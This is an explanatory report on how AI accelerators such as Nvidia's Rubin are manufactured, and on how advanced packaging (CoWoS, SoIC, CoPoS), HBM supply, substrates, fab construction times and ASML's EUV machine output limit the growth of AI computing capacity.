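# Advanced chip packaging and foundry capacity as limits on AI compute

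## How is an AI chip made, and who makes its parts?

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD sells a competing line, while Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon designs Trainium chips, both mainly for their own data centers. The largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, so the computing power available to AI developers depends heavily on how many of these chips factories make. Since 2023, buyers have wanted more accelerators than factories could make.

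Every frontier accelerator requires logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. HBM holds the data and feeds it to them. Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into one unit, with connections far denser than a circuit board allows. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which reached customers in 2026, is a useful example to follow from finished design to server.

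Nvidia is fabless, meaning it designs chips but owns no factory that could make them. According to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), it relies on suppliers for "all phases of the manufacturing process". The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic dies for Rubin. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs.

### From design to tested die

When engineers finish a design, they send the foundry a file describing the shapes on every layer of the chip, a step called tape-out. The foundry uses the file to make masks, or reticles, which are plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of them. Light blurs at this scale, so the foundry distorts the mask patterns in advance to make the printed shapes come out right. These corrections take a lot of computation. TSMC runs some of it on Nvidia's GPUs, which Nvidia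 says improves cost-effectiveness or cycle time by 20 to 50 percent over conventional processors. If the engineers find a serious error after tape-out, they usually have to pay for new masks and wait for another pass through the factory.

Fabrication, or the front end of chipmaking, starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, one rectangle at a time, until it has covered the disc. Other machines then etch the exposed pattern, deposit new material and polish the surface flat. These steps repeat layer by layer, forming the transistors first and then many levels of metal wiring above them.

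Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a process node. Node names such as "3 nm" once referred to a physical dimension but are now only labels, though a newer node still fits more transistors into the same area. According to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's Rubin generation uses a 3 nm process, while the previous generation, Blackwell, used a 5 nm-class process. Rubin is therefore at the leading edge, which means the newest nodes in volume production, currently the 3 nm and 2 nm classes.

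A finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies. Before the wafer is cut, a tester lowers fine probes onto each die, runs electrical checks and records which dies work. A saw or laser then separates them. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts a Rubin die at around 800 mm². A wafer has room for roughly 65 whole dies of that size, after allowing for waste around its circular edge.

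Not all 65 dies will work. The share that does, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get bigger. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random with density D, and a die of area A has no defects with probability e^(−AD). At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a 4 cm² die has no defects 67 percent of the time and an 8 cm² die only 45 percent. Real losses are smaller than this suggests, because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. They can still be expensive. Nvidia said in its annual report that low-yielding Blackwell material reduced its gross margin in the second quarter of fiscal 2025.

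### Why the largest chips consist of several dies

A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², in one exposure. This maximum is called the reticle limit, and a Rubin die comes close to it. A designer who wants more silicon than that in one processor has to join dies together. Rubin has two compute dies connected by a very fast link, and Nvidia counts 336 billion transistors across the package. Blackwell also had two compute dies, with 208 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's comparison of the generations.

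Even if the machines had no such limit, designers would have reason to split large dies to improve yield. In the model above, a single 16 cm² die would be free of defects only 20 percent of the time. If the manufacturer instead makes the design as two halves, tests them, throws away the bad ones and pairs the good ones, 45 percent of the silicon ends up in a product. Without testing, two halves chosen at random would both be good 20 percent of the time, the same as the single die.

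Designers can also put different functions on separate dies. SemiAnalysis points out that Rubin moves its input and output circuits, which exchange data with the rest of the system, from the main dies to small separate dies called chiplets. This frees space for computation on the main dies, whose size the reticle limit restricts.

But each additional die makes the package harder to assemble, because the die must be precisely aligned and bonded and the package has to grow to hold it. Nvidia seems to have run into this already. HWCooling mentions behind-the-scenes reports that the company dropped a four-die package over technical problems, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relays similar accounts from the Taiwanese press about the 2027 successor. Neither is an official statement.

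### Memory stacks

An accelerator can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. HBM narrows the gap by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. The memory maker fabricates the dies on its own wafers, thins them, runs tiny vertical connections through the silicon, and bonds them in a stack on a base die that communicates with the processor.

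Rubin has eight such stacks of twelve memory dies each, for up to 288 GB in total, or 36 GB per stack and 3 GB per die. One GPU therefore contains 96 memory dies and two compute dies. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack needs 576 stacks, according to a December report by Park Ji-eun (2026) for the Korean outlet iNews24.

Taller stacks have lower yields because one bad layer can make all the good layers in a stack unusable. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, only about 89 percent of stacks are bonded correctly throughout.

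SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply essentially all of the world's HBM, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain. The memory and foundry businesses overlap a little, because TSMC makes the base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4, the generation used in Rubin, while Samsung makes its own.

### Packaging, testing and the server

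Packaging and the testing that goes with it make up the back end. Most AI accelerators use TSMC's CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) packaging. The compute dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries signals between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, a small rigid board whose coarser wiring leads out to the server. Rubin's memory delivers up to 22 terabytes per second, which takes thousands of separate wires per stack, more than an ordinary circuit board has room for.

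Other firms make the substrates, and the main ones include Kinsus and Unimicron of Taiwan, Ibiden of Japan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea. In November 2026, Nvidia announced new agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, alongside packaging work with Amkor and SPIL. Amkor and SPIL are outsourced semiconductor assembly and test contractors (OSATs), and SPIL belongs to ASE, the largest OSAT. Amkor's site in Arizona is close to TSMC's factories there, and The Next Web's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* notes that it could package their wafers without shipping them to Asia.

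The completed package then goes through final test at working speed and temperature. A failure at this stage costs much more than one on the wafer, because the manufacturer may lose two good compute dies and eight good memory stacks along with whatever failed. This is why the parts are tested so heavily before assembly.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Quanta then mount the GPUs on boards with central processors, networking and power components, build the boards into trays and slide the trays into racks. Nvidia's main Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. Its compute trays have no internal cables or fans, which simplifies assembly. Many companies do this work, but they all depend on a handful of factories for GPUs. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports more than 80 partners at over 350 sites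 in 30 countries.

### Who buys from whom

Nvidia buys its wafers mostly from TSMC, though it also lists Samsung as a foundry in its annual report. It buys memory from all three HBM makers. It may buy memory and substrates directly and leave its suppliers to buy most other materials, so Nvidia can own a memory stack that TSMC installs. In June 2026, Nvidia and SK Hynix also announced a multiyear partnership to develop future memory and expand its supply (Nvidia, 2026).

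AMD works in much the same way. It too is fabless, and TSMC makes the 3 nm dies for its MI350 accelerator.

Google decides what a TPU should do and how its main circuits work, and a chip company, usually Broadcom and more recently also MediaTek, helps turn this into something a factory can build. The partner contributes ready-made circuits for fast communication, works out much of the physical layout and deals with the manufacturers, so an order for TPUs can reach TSMC under Broadcom's name. Nvidia's announcement of its own offering for companies that design custom accelerators lists the integration of several dies, packaging, HBM, input and output, and networking, all of which need engineering and qualification before production. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium, also with outside help on the physical design, and TSMC makes these chips too. Epoch AI places Trainium2 in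 the 5 nm class and Google's seventh-generation TPU at 3 nm.

Only two other companies, Samsung and Intel, offer outside customers logic manufacturing near TSMC's level. Samsung is the only company that makes both advanced logic and HBM and also does advanced packaging. Intel makes processors of its own design, runs a packaging business, and has been trying to win foundry customers. Moving a chip from TSMC to either company means redoing much of the physical design, making new masks and qualifying the result, because each foundry has its own design rules and library of basic circuits. Nvidia's annual report lists the expense and delay of qualifying a new foundry as a risk.

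### How long one chip takes

Epoch AI estimates that logic dies leave fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and go through CoWoS packaging roughly 8 weeks before it ships. The HBM must be on hand when packaging starts, so its buyer needs it at least 8 weeks before shipment. For a GPU shipping on October 1, 2026, the dies would leave fabrication around June 11 and be packaged around August 6. Epoch treats these lags as uncertain ranges, and they are best read as typical values.

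A new design takes much longer to reach customers. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in 2025 that Rubin was "in fab" and that volume production would follow the next year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. At the end of May 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that the platform was ramping into full production and promised shipments from the fall. In November it reported that volume shipments had begun in the third quarter. Much of that time goes into testing early silicon, correcting faults and qualifying the memory and the package. Park reports that the last step, from the first production rack to delivery to customers, took only a month.

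Buyers can wait longer than either the 16 weeks or the final month would suggest. Nvidia's annual report says lead times for some supplies have grown beyond 12 months, and that the company has paid premiums and deposits to secure capacity. Presumably buyers spend much of that wait in a queue, since the physical work on an established product takes much less time.

### What it means for an input to bind

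A Rubin GPU needs two compute dies, eight HBM stacks and one pass through packaging. Suppose that in some month Nvidia can get 240 good dies, 800 stacks and packaging for 90 GPUs. The dies are enough for 120 GPUs and the memory for 100, but Nvidia can make only 90. Packaging is the binding constraint, the input that would raise output if its supply alone increased. Doubling the supply of dies would not add any GPUs, while packaging for another 10 would raise output to 100. Packaging beyond that would not help, because the memory would run out and become the binding constraint.

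Even an inexpensive input can limit production. Akimitsu points out that when an input is a small share of a product's cost, a rise in its price hardly matters, but losing the input stops production. Nvidia has had a mild version of this problem, and its annual report acknowledges that missing components have delayed sales of finished products.

The mix of parts in an AI chip is fixed only in the short run. Given a year or two, a designer can plan a chip with fewer memory stacks, smaller dies or a different kind of package, but little can be done within a single quarter. Production lags also delay the effects of a shortage. If packaging falls short in August, fewer GPUs are available in October, and the dies that TSMC finished in June for the missing GPUs remain in storage.

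## How does advanced packaging work, and what limits its output?

Most of the work in CoWoS takes place on 300 mm wafers, so the industry counts packaging capacity in wafers per month, as it does for logic. A logic wafer has room for about 65 dies the size of Rubin's, but a packaging wafer fits fewer than 20 of the largest interposers now in production. The number of interposers per wafer falls as packages grow, and it affects output more than packaging yield, which TSMC puts above 98 percent.

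### CoWoS step by step

Chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) packaging is named for its order of assembly. Chips go on a wafer, and then pieces of that wafer go on a substrate. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and other TSMC engineers, describes the process.

Advanced packaging starts with the interposer. A factory etches deep holes into a blank silicon wafer and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which will later carry power and signals down to the substrate. The factory then builds several layers of copper wiring above the vias, and it can add trench capacitors, which steady the voltage when a compute die suddenly draws more current. The interposer has no transistors, so making it doesn't require a leading-edge factory.

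A bonding machine then attaches the dies and memory stacks, which have already been tested individually, to the interposer. Each part has thousands of microbumps on its underside, which are solder-tipped contacts 30 to 60 micrometers apart. The machine picks up one part at a time, lines up its microbumps with the pads on the interposer, and heats the solder until it joins. A Rubin package needs ten placements for its compute dies and memory stacks, and more for its small input and output chiplets.

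A liquid resin called underfill then flows into the gap beneath the parts and hardens around the bumps. It spreads stress that would otherwise fall on the outermost joints. A second resin, the molding compound, fills the spaces between the parts and makes the wafer solid enough to handle.

The vias don't yet reach the back of the wafer. TSMC grinds the silicon away until their ends appear, adds larger solder bumps (C4 bumps) and cuts the wafer into modules, as WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* explains. It then places each module on an organic substrate and melts the larger bumps to join the two. Finally, TSMC attaches either a stiffening ring or a metal lid, with heat-conducting material under the lid, and sends the package to final test.

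Making the interposer first lets the manufacturer discard a faulty one before mounting expensive parts on it. Once the solder and underfill have set, removing a good die is rarely practical.

### Silicon, organic and bridged interposers

The original version, CoWoS-S, has a single-piece silicon interposer and has been in production since 2012. Silicon allows very fine wiring, but the reticle limit applies to the interposer as it does to a compute die. To make an interposer larger than one exposure, the factory has to print several mask patterns side by side and connect the wires at the seams, a technique called stitching.

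Hu and colleagues report that TSMC reached about 2,500 mm², or three reticles, by stitching four masks, but they considered four reticles "extremely challenging". Extra exposures slow the lithography machine, errors at the seams are hard to control, and a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. TSMC's *CoWoS®* now lists a maximum of 3.3 reticles for CoWoS-S and recommends the other two CoWoS variants for anything larger.

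CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. The flexible polymer absorbs some of the strain between the dies and the substrate. The wiring is coarser, with lines and gaps each 2 micrometers wide, so each layer can carry about 250 wires per millimeter of die edge. TSMC has made this version in volume since 2023.

In CoWoS-L, small silicon bridges carry the dense connections between neighboring parts, and coarser wiring carries the other connections. The finest bridges that Hu and colleagues describe have 0.8-micrometer lines and gaps, or about 625 wires per millimeter in each layer. To build the interposer, TSMC forms copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, places tested bridges between them, fills the gaps with molding compound and polishes the surface flat. It then adds a layer of wiring, and the remaining steps are much the same as before.

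The yield model from the previous section shows why bridges help. If interposer wiring had, for illustration, 0.01 serious defects per square centimeter, a 25 cm² silicon interposer would be free of them 78 percent of the time, and a 47 cm² interposer 62 percent of the time. A 1 cm² bridge would be good 99 percent of the time, and the manufacturer can test each bridge before using it. Bridges also need no stitching.

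CoWoS-L is the variant that has allowed packages to grow. TSMC started volume production of a 3.5-reticle version in 2024. By April 2026, it was producing CoWoS at 5.5 reticles, and it plans a 14-reticle version for 2028 with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks (TSMC, 2026). Earlier roadmaps had stopped at 9.5 reticles (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*). On the October 2026 earnings call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, rounded the current size to five reticles and said that versions of nine and 14 were in development (张, *台积电法说会*).

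### Stacking logic dies with SoIC

CoWoS places dies side by side on an interposer. SoIC (System on Integrated Chips), another TSMC method, stacks dies on top of each other, and the stack can then go on a CoWoS interposer in place of a single die.

SemiWiki's *TSMC 3D Fabric™ Wiki* describes SoIC as direct copper-to-copper hybrid bonding, which uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat and presses them together so that the insulating material around the copper pads sticks. Heat then makes the copper expand and fuse. The pads can sit much closer together than soldered ones because there is no molten solder to spread sideways and short-circuit neighboring contacts.

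Jun He, the TSMC vice president in charge of advanced packaging, said in an August 2026 talk that the pitch, the distance from one contact to the next, reached 6 micrometers in 2025 and should reach 4.5 by 2029 (reported in TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*, 2026). He also claimed more than 50 times the connection density, which the arithmetic supports if the comparison is with ordinary microbumps. Bumps 45 micrometers apart give about 490 connections per square millimeter, and pads 6 micrometers apart give about 28,000, or 56 times as many.

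Stacking saves interposer area, because the upper die takes up no extra room. But heat from one die in the stack has to pass through the other to reach the cooler. TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* lists heat in stacked dies among the industry's main problems this year. Bonding is also difficult, because one speck of dust can hold two flat surfaces apart over an area far wider than the speck. SoIC therefore needs conditions closer to those in a wafer factory than in an ordinary packaging plant, and TSMC classes it as front-end technology.

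### Warping, misalignment and heat

Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius of warming, while a typical organic substrate expands by about 15. This difference causes many of the problems in large packages.

A square interposer of 5.5 reticles is about 69 mm wide. If the solder sets at around 220 °C and the package then cools by 200 degrees, a substrate free to move would shrink about 80 micrometers more than the silicon, measured from the center to the edge. But the solder holds the two together, so the package bends, and the joints near the corners take the most strain. For a given curvature, the gap at the package's edges increases with the square of its width, so doubling the width quadruples the gap.

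Nvidia had this problem with Blackwell, an early large product to use CoWoS-L. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* relays 2024 reports that parts of the package expanded by different amounts, warping it, and that Nvidia had to change the GPU's metal layers and bumps. An Nvidia spokesperson called the changes a normal part of development and said a new mask had fixed the problem.

In TSMC's own tests the year before, Hu and colleagues had put a CoWoS-L package with a 43 by 58 mm interposer through 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 and 125 °C and found no significant change in electrical resistance. But that package was a test vehicle. A working GPU has its own wiring, bump layout and hot spots, so each new design can bring the problem back.

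Warping also makes alignment harder. With bumps 30 micrometers apart, a bonding machine must place each die within a few micrometers of its target, on a surface that may not be flat. In CoWoS-L, the dies that go on top may also fail to line up with a bridge if the molding compound shifts it while hardening.

Heat is also a problem for memory, because HBM stacks sit very close to the compute dies and memory cells lose their stored charge faster as they get hotter. In October 2026, Samsung was extending its cooling work beyond the memory stack because packages were growing, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged CoWoS*. TechInsights expects the move to 16-die stacks to increase thermal and yield risks.

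### What a failed package costs

Despite these difficulties, TSMC reports very high yields. Jun He said the yield for 5.5-reticle CoWoS was consistently above 98 percent across several customers' products, and as high as 99 percent in some cases. These are TSMC's own numbers, and it competes with Intel for packaging customers. Focus Taiwan puts the yield of Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, at about 90 percent.

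The difference between a 98 and a 90 percent yield is larger than it looks because each failed package also wastes good parts. Suppose a line assembles 100,000 packages, each with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, as in Rubin. At a 98 percent yield, it loses 2,000 packages, which contain 4,000 compute dies and 16,000 HBM stacks. At 90 percent, it loses five times as many of each. A September 2026 column in DIGITIMES puts HBM at close to half the cost of a packaged GPU.

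Larger packages have more parts that can go wrong. TSMC's planned 14-reticle version has roughly 30. If a ten-part package yields 98 percent and every part carries the same risk, a 30-part package would yield about 94 percent, and each failure would lose about three times as much. TSMC has time to improve the process before 2028, so this is more an illustration than a forecast.

At today's sizes, though, raising yields from 98 percent to 100 percent would increase output by only 2 percent. TSMC has to get the rest of its growth by processing more wafers or fitting more packages on each one.

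### How many interposers fit on a wafer

Squares leave part of a round wafer unused, and larger squares leave more. The counts below assume square interposers, a reticle of 858 mm² and an unusable 3 mm rim on the wafer, which leaves a circle 294 mm across. Each row can shift sideways to fit as many squares as possible. For example, the wafer fits 17 interposers of 3.3 reticles each, in rows of two, four, five, four and two. The last column gives the count for a square panel 310 mm on each side.

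| Interposer size | Width | Interposers per 300 mm wafer | Total interposer area per wafer | Interposers per 310 mm panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 53 mm | 17 | 56 reticles | 25 |
| 5.5 reticles | 69 mm | 10 | 55 reticles | 16 |
| 9 reticles | 88 mm | 5 | 45 reticles | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 110 mm | 3 | 42 reticles | 4 |

These are approximations because real interposers are often rectangular. Hu and colleagues also use a slightly smaller reticle of about 830 mm², but that changes each wafer count by at most one.

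A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month can therefore make up to 170,000 packages at 3.3 reticles, 100,000 at 5.5 and 50,000 at nine. If every customer moved from 5.5 to nine reticles, TSMC would have to double its packaging capacity to ship the same number of accelerators.

Counting packages exaggerates the loss of computing power, however, because a bigger package holds more silicon. Total interposer area per wafer, the more useful measure for AI compute, falls by only 18 percent between 5.5 and nine reticles, because more of the wafer is wasted around the edge. A forecast that converts wafers per month into accelerators, and accelerators into computing power, has to use the same package size in both steps.

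The counts also show why packaging takes so many wafers. A logic wafer with 65 good dies would supply 32 two-die packages. At 5.5 reticles each, those packages would need more than three packaging wafers. Defects in the compute dies lower the ratio, but such a design would still need considerably more packaging wafers than logic wafers.

TSMC intends to go further still. It plans a system of 40 reticles for 2029, called SoW-X, which would take up a whole wafer.

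### From round wafers to square panels

TSMC plans to reduce the waste at the wafer's edge with CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. TechNews' *台積電加速布局 CoPoS，台灣面板廠及相關材料、設備商藉 FOPLP 卡位玻璃基板先機* (2026) gives the target size as 310 by 310 mm.

Such a panel has 36 percent more area than a 300 mm wafer, but it holds 60 percent more 5.5-reticle interposers and 80 percent more nine-reticle ones. TechPowerUp mentions a more than fivefold gain in usable area. That figure seems to compare the whole panel with a single 120 by 150 mm package, so it is of little use for estimating output.

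The gain from using panels instead of wafers depends on how well the interposer's shape fits the panel. With square interposers of 14 reticles, the panel holds four and the wafer three, a gain of only a third. With interposers of 101 by 119 mm, which have almost the same area, the panel holds six and the wafer still holds three.

Switching from round wafers to panels means replacing much of the equipment, because existing machines hold, coat and inspect round wafers. *Global suppliers race accelerates* (Chen, 2026) reports that suppliers have installed the first demonstration tools at VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary, and that the panels will be glass. Glass is stiff and manufacturers can adjust how much it expands, which helps limit warping. But it is also brittle, and manufacturers must make thousands of tiny holes wherever signals pass through it and fill them with copper without cracking the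 glass. *台積電攻CoPoS先進封裝 玻璃核心基板量產良率成關鍵* (CNA, 2026) calls the production yield of glass-core substrates a key condition for CoPoS.

Estimates of when CoPoS will reach commercial production have moved back. A 2025 TechPowerUp item put mass production between the end of 2028 and early 2029. TechNews, citing the research firm TrendForce, puts pilot production in 2027. By July 2026, DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) put commercial use at the end of the decade because vias through glass are hard to make. The later date looks more plausible, since the tools were only entering validation in June.

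Even then, CoPoS may not suit the most demanding chips. TSMC expects to keep using CoWoS for the largest AI processors for some time (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*). On the October call, Wei presented CoPoS mainly as a way to control future costs. Any relief for the current shortage has to come from more CoWoS lines.

### What a new packaging line needs

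A packaging line needs a cleanroom, because dust can ruin wiring and joints this small. At a symposium in May 2026, TSMC said it had 18 factories and packaging plants under construction or recently started, five of them only for advanced packaging (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Symposium*). By August, it already had ten packaging facilities operating.

The building then needs bonding machines, molding presses, grinders, plating and lithography equipment, and testers. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts lead times for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. A tool that TSMC ordered in December 2026 would therefore arrive between July and September 2027 at the earliest, and engineers would still have to install and qualify it. In July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders and worried about late deliveries.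 In October, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, also described equipment supply as tight, though he was talking about the company's purchases in general.

CoWoS-S lines also need silicon interposers. In October 2026, the American foundry GlobalFoundries agreed to make them in New York for TSMC, in a five-year deal worth $2 billion. Production will start ramping up in the first half of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). The deal shows that TSMC is willing to outsource this step, but it won't increase supply before 2028.

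Package substrates are harder to replace. A typical one has a stiff core of resin and woven glass cloth, with alternating layers of copper wiring and an insulating film called ABF (Ajinomoto build-up film) on both sides. The largest packages need special grades of glass cloth that expand very little, which helps keep the packages flat.

Jun He named ABF substrates and memory as the main bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, and said substrates were likely to stay tight for the next few years. He was talking about finished substrates, but a shortage of glass cloth would also reach TSMC as a shortage of substrates. Packages are also growing, which puts more pressure on substrate supply. Hu and colleagues built a test package with a 70 by 76 mm substrate. TSMC planned a 120 by 150 mm substrate, 3.4 times the area, for the 9.5-reticle package on its earlier roadmap, according to TechSpot.

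Among the things a new line needs, reports of a shortage in 2026 are clearest for substrates, followed by equipment. Cleanrooms take time to build, but TSMC has many on the way. CoWoS capacity was still short in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES, even though He had said in August that TSMC was getting "very close" to meeting demand.

When substrates run short, buyers turn to additional suppliers. He pointed out that this makes the packaging process harder to control, because materials from different suppliers respond differently to heat and mechanical stress. Settings that keep a package flat with one company's substrate may not work with another's. TSMC now plans to publish its conditions for a new package six quarters before production so suppliers can test against them. He said such early cooperation had already cut the development time for each CoWoS generation from about two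 years to one.

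## Why does it take years to add leading-edge wafer capacity?

A factory for leading-edge wafers, called a fab, takes much longer to prepare than a packaging line, and the time depends on whether the process it will run already exists. In July 2026, C.C. Wei said that developing a new node such as A14, building capacity for it and ramping up production now takes five to seven years, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In January, he said that adding a fab for a node already in production takes two to three years, in remarks that the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

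Rubin uses a 3 nm process that TSMC already runs, so the two to three years apply to most of the AI chips now in short supply. The longer period applies to companies that want to enter the business and to chips planned for the end of the decade.

### From test chips to a full factory

Process development accounts for most of the difference. Engineers choose a transistor design, work out the many hundreds of steps that will produce it, and run test wafers. A wafer spends roughly three months or more in the fab, so a team that changes an early step can wait that long to see the effect on a finished chip. Many test chips contain SRAM, a simple type of memory whose repeating cells make faults easy to locate.

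A14 was well into this stage by July 2026. TSMC reported a yield close to 90 percent on 256-megabit SRAM, and customers were already sending in designs. Even so, TSMC plans to start risk production only in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In risk production, the foundry makes customers' chips before it has finished qualifying the process, and the customers accept that more chips may fail.

While development continues, the company can choose a site and arrange land, permits, water and electricity. It then builds the shell, which has to isolate the machines from vibration, filter the air and distribute very pure water and dozens of gases. TSMC usually gives the total time rather than the duration of each stage, but analysts have identified the shell as the current obstacle. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argue that TSMC can't start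 more N3 wafers because it has run out of cleanroom space. They expected the lack of space to keep supply below demand for two years from March 2026.

Once the cleanroom is ready, technicians install the machines, connect them and adjust each one until it gives the same results as its counterpart in an existing fab. Customers must then approve chips from the new line. In October 2026, the building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete and the company was moving machines in, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's Chinese transcript of that month's earnings call. That leaves about nine to 11 months for the rest of installation, qualification and the first production wafers.

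Some projects take less than two years. On the same call, TSMC announced another N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months after the call. TSMC already has fabs in Tainan, so it may have had land and power ready, and it may have started work before the announcement. An established site probably saves the most time in the early stages, since installing the machines takes as long there as anywhere else.

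A fab still takes time to fill after volume production starts. N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 but brought in only 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third. N2 revenue roughly tripled between those two quarters if wafer revenue grew as fast as TSMC's total revenue. Ramps can also go badly. Chiam and colleagues write that the first version of N3 had yield problems and cost too much for what it offered, and that more customers adopted the node only after TSMC released a simpler version.

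All this delays the effect of new spending. Wei said in January that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029.

### Why a new fab needs machines from ASML

The finest patterns on a leading-edge chip require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers for the most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The shorter wavelength prints fine lines in one exposure where DUV would need several, each of which must align with the last.

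EUV light is hard to produce and handle. Inside the machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass would absorb the light, so it travels through a vacuum and reflects off extremely smooth mirrors. Few suppliers can make such parts, which is one reason ASML can't increase production quickly.

A leading-edge wafer goes through EUV machines many times, once per exposure, and through DUV machines for its coarser layers. If a fab had too few of either, other equipment would sit idle.

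ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA EUV machines, the standard type. In July, it planned to increase that by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was considering another 30 percent increase in 2028, to about 110. It had the same growth in mind for immersion DUV machines, from around 130 in 2026.

NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. ASML's newer high-NA machines print finer details, but only half the area in one exposure. A die the size of Rubin's would therefore have to be stitched together from multiple exposures, as large silicon interposers are. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt high-NA machines until 2030, when Wei expects them to be mature and affordable enough for volume production, so its output depends on low-NA machines until then.

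### Will lithography be the next limit?

On a podcast in March 2026, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, argued that the supply of EUV machines would limit AI computing to about 200 gigawatts in 2030, measured by the electricity the chips would draw. The forecast depends heavily on his assumption that each machine can expose 75 wafers an hour. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiWiki forum thread about the SemiAnalysis article, user nl objected that ASML's specifications for recent models are roughly 165 to 220 wafers an hour, and estimated that the limit would then be 400 to 500 gigawatts.

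The machines' rated speeds are probably too optimistic. They assume a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimeter, but chipmakers often use more because a low dose causes random printing errors. The real dose might be 60, which would double the exposure time. Moving and aligning the wafer would take as long as before, so a machine rated at 165 wafers an hour would process at least 83, and one rated at 220 would process at least 110.

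With some downtime, 75 wafers an hour is therefore reasonable for the slower model. The faster model would have to be idle about a third of the time to average so few. If it ran 90 percent of the time at the higher dose, it would expose about 99 wafers an hour, and Patel's limit would rise to around 260 gigawatts. So his estimate looks somewhat low, but the specifications alone don't justify doubling it.

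As another test, the table below uses ASML's production plans to estimate how much new wafer capacity each year's machines could support if every wafer needed 20 EUV exposures. The 20 is illustrative, since the actual number varies by process. The lower throughput figure is Patel's, and the higher one is the bottom of the range in the specifications.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Wafers per month at 75 exposures an hour | Wafers per month at 165 exposures an hour |
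|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 180,000 | 390,000 |
| 2027 | 85 | 230,000 | 510,000 |
| 2028 | 110 | 300,000 | 660,000 |

Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphones will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and that all non-AI uses, including smartphones, will take about 40 percent of N3 output. TSMC's total N3 output must then be at least 1.1 million wafers a year, or about 90,000 a month. Even at 75 exposures an hour, the EUV machines that ASML can build in 2026 would support nearly twice that many wafers.

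TSMC's N3 lines will get only some of these machines, because TSMC's N2 and A14 lines, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers need them too. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that EUV machines were the main limit on N3 in 2026, which fits Chiam and colleagues' view that TSMC was short of cleanrooms.

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet customers' demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September and was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028 on. Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, and customers generally expected the industry's shortage to last until at least 2028, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026).

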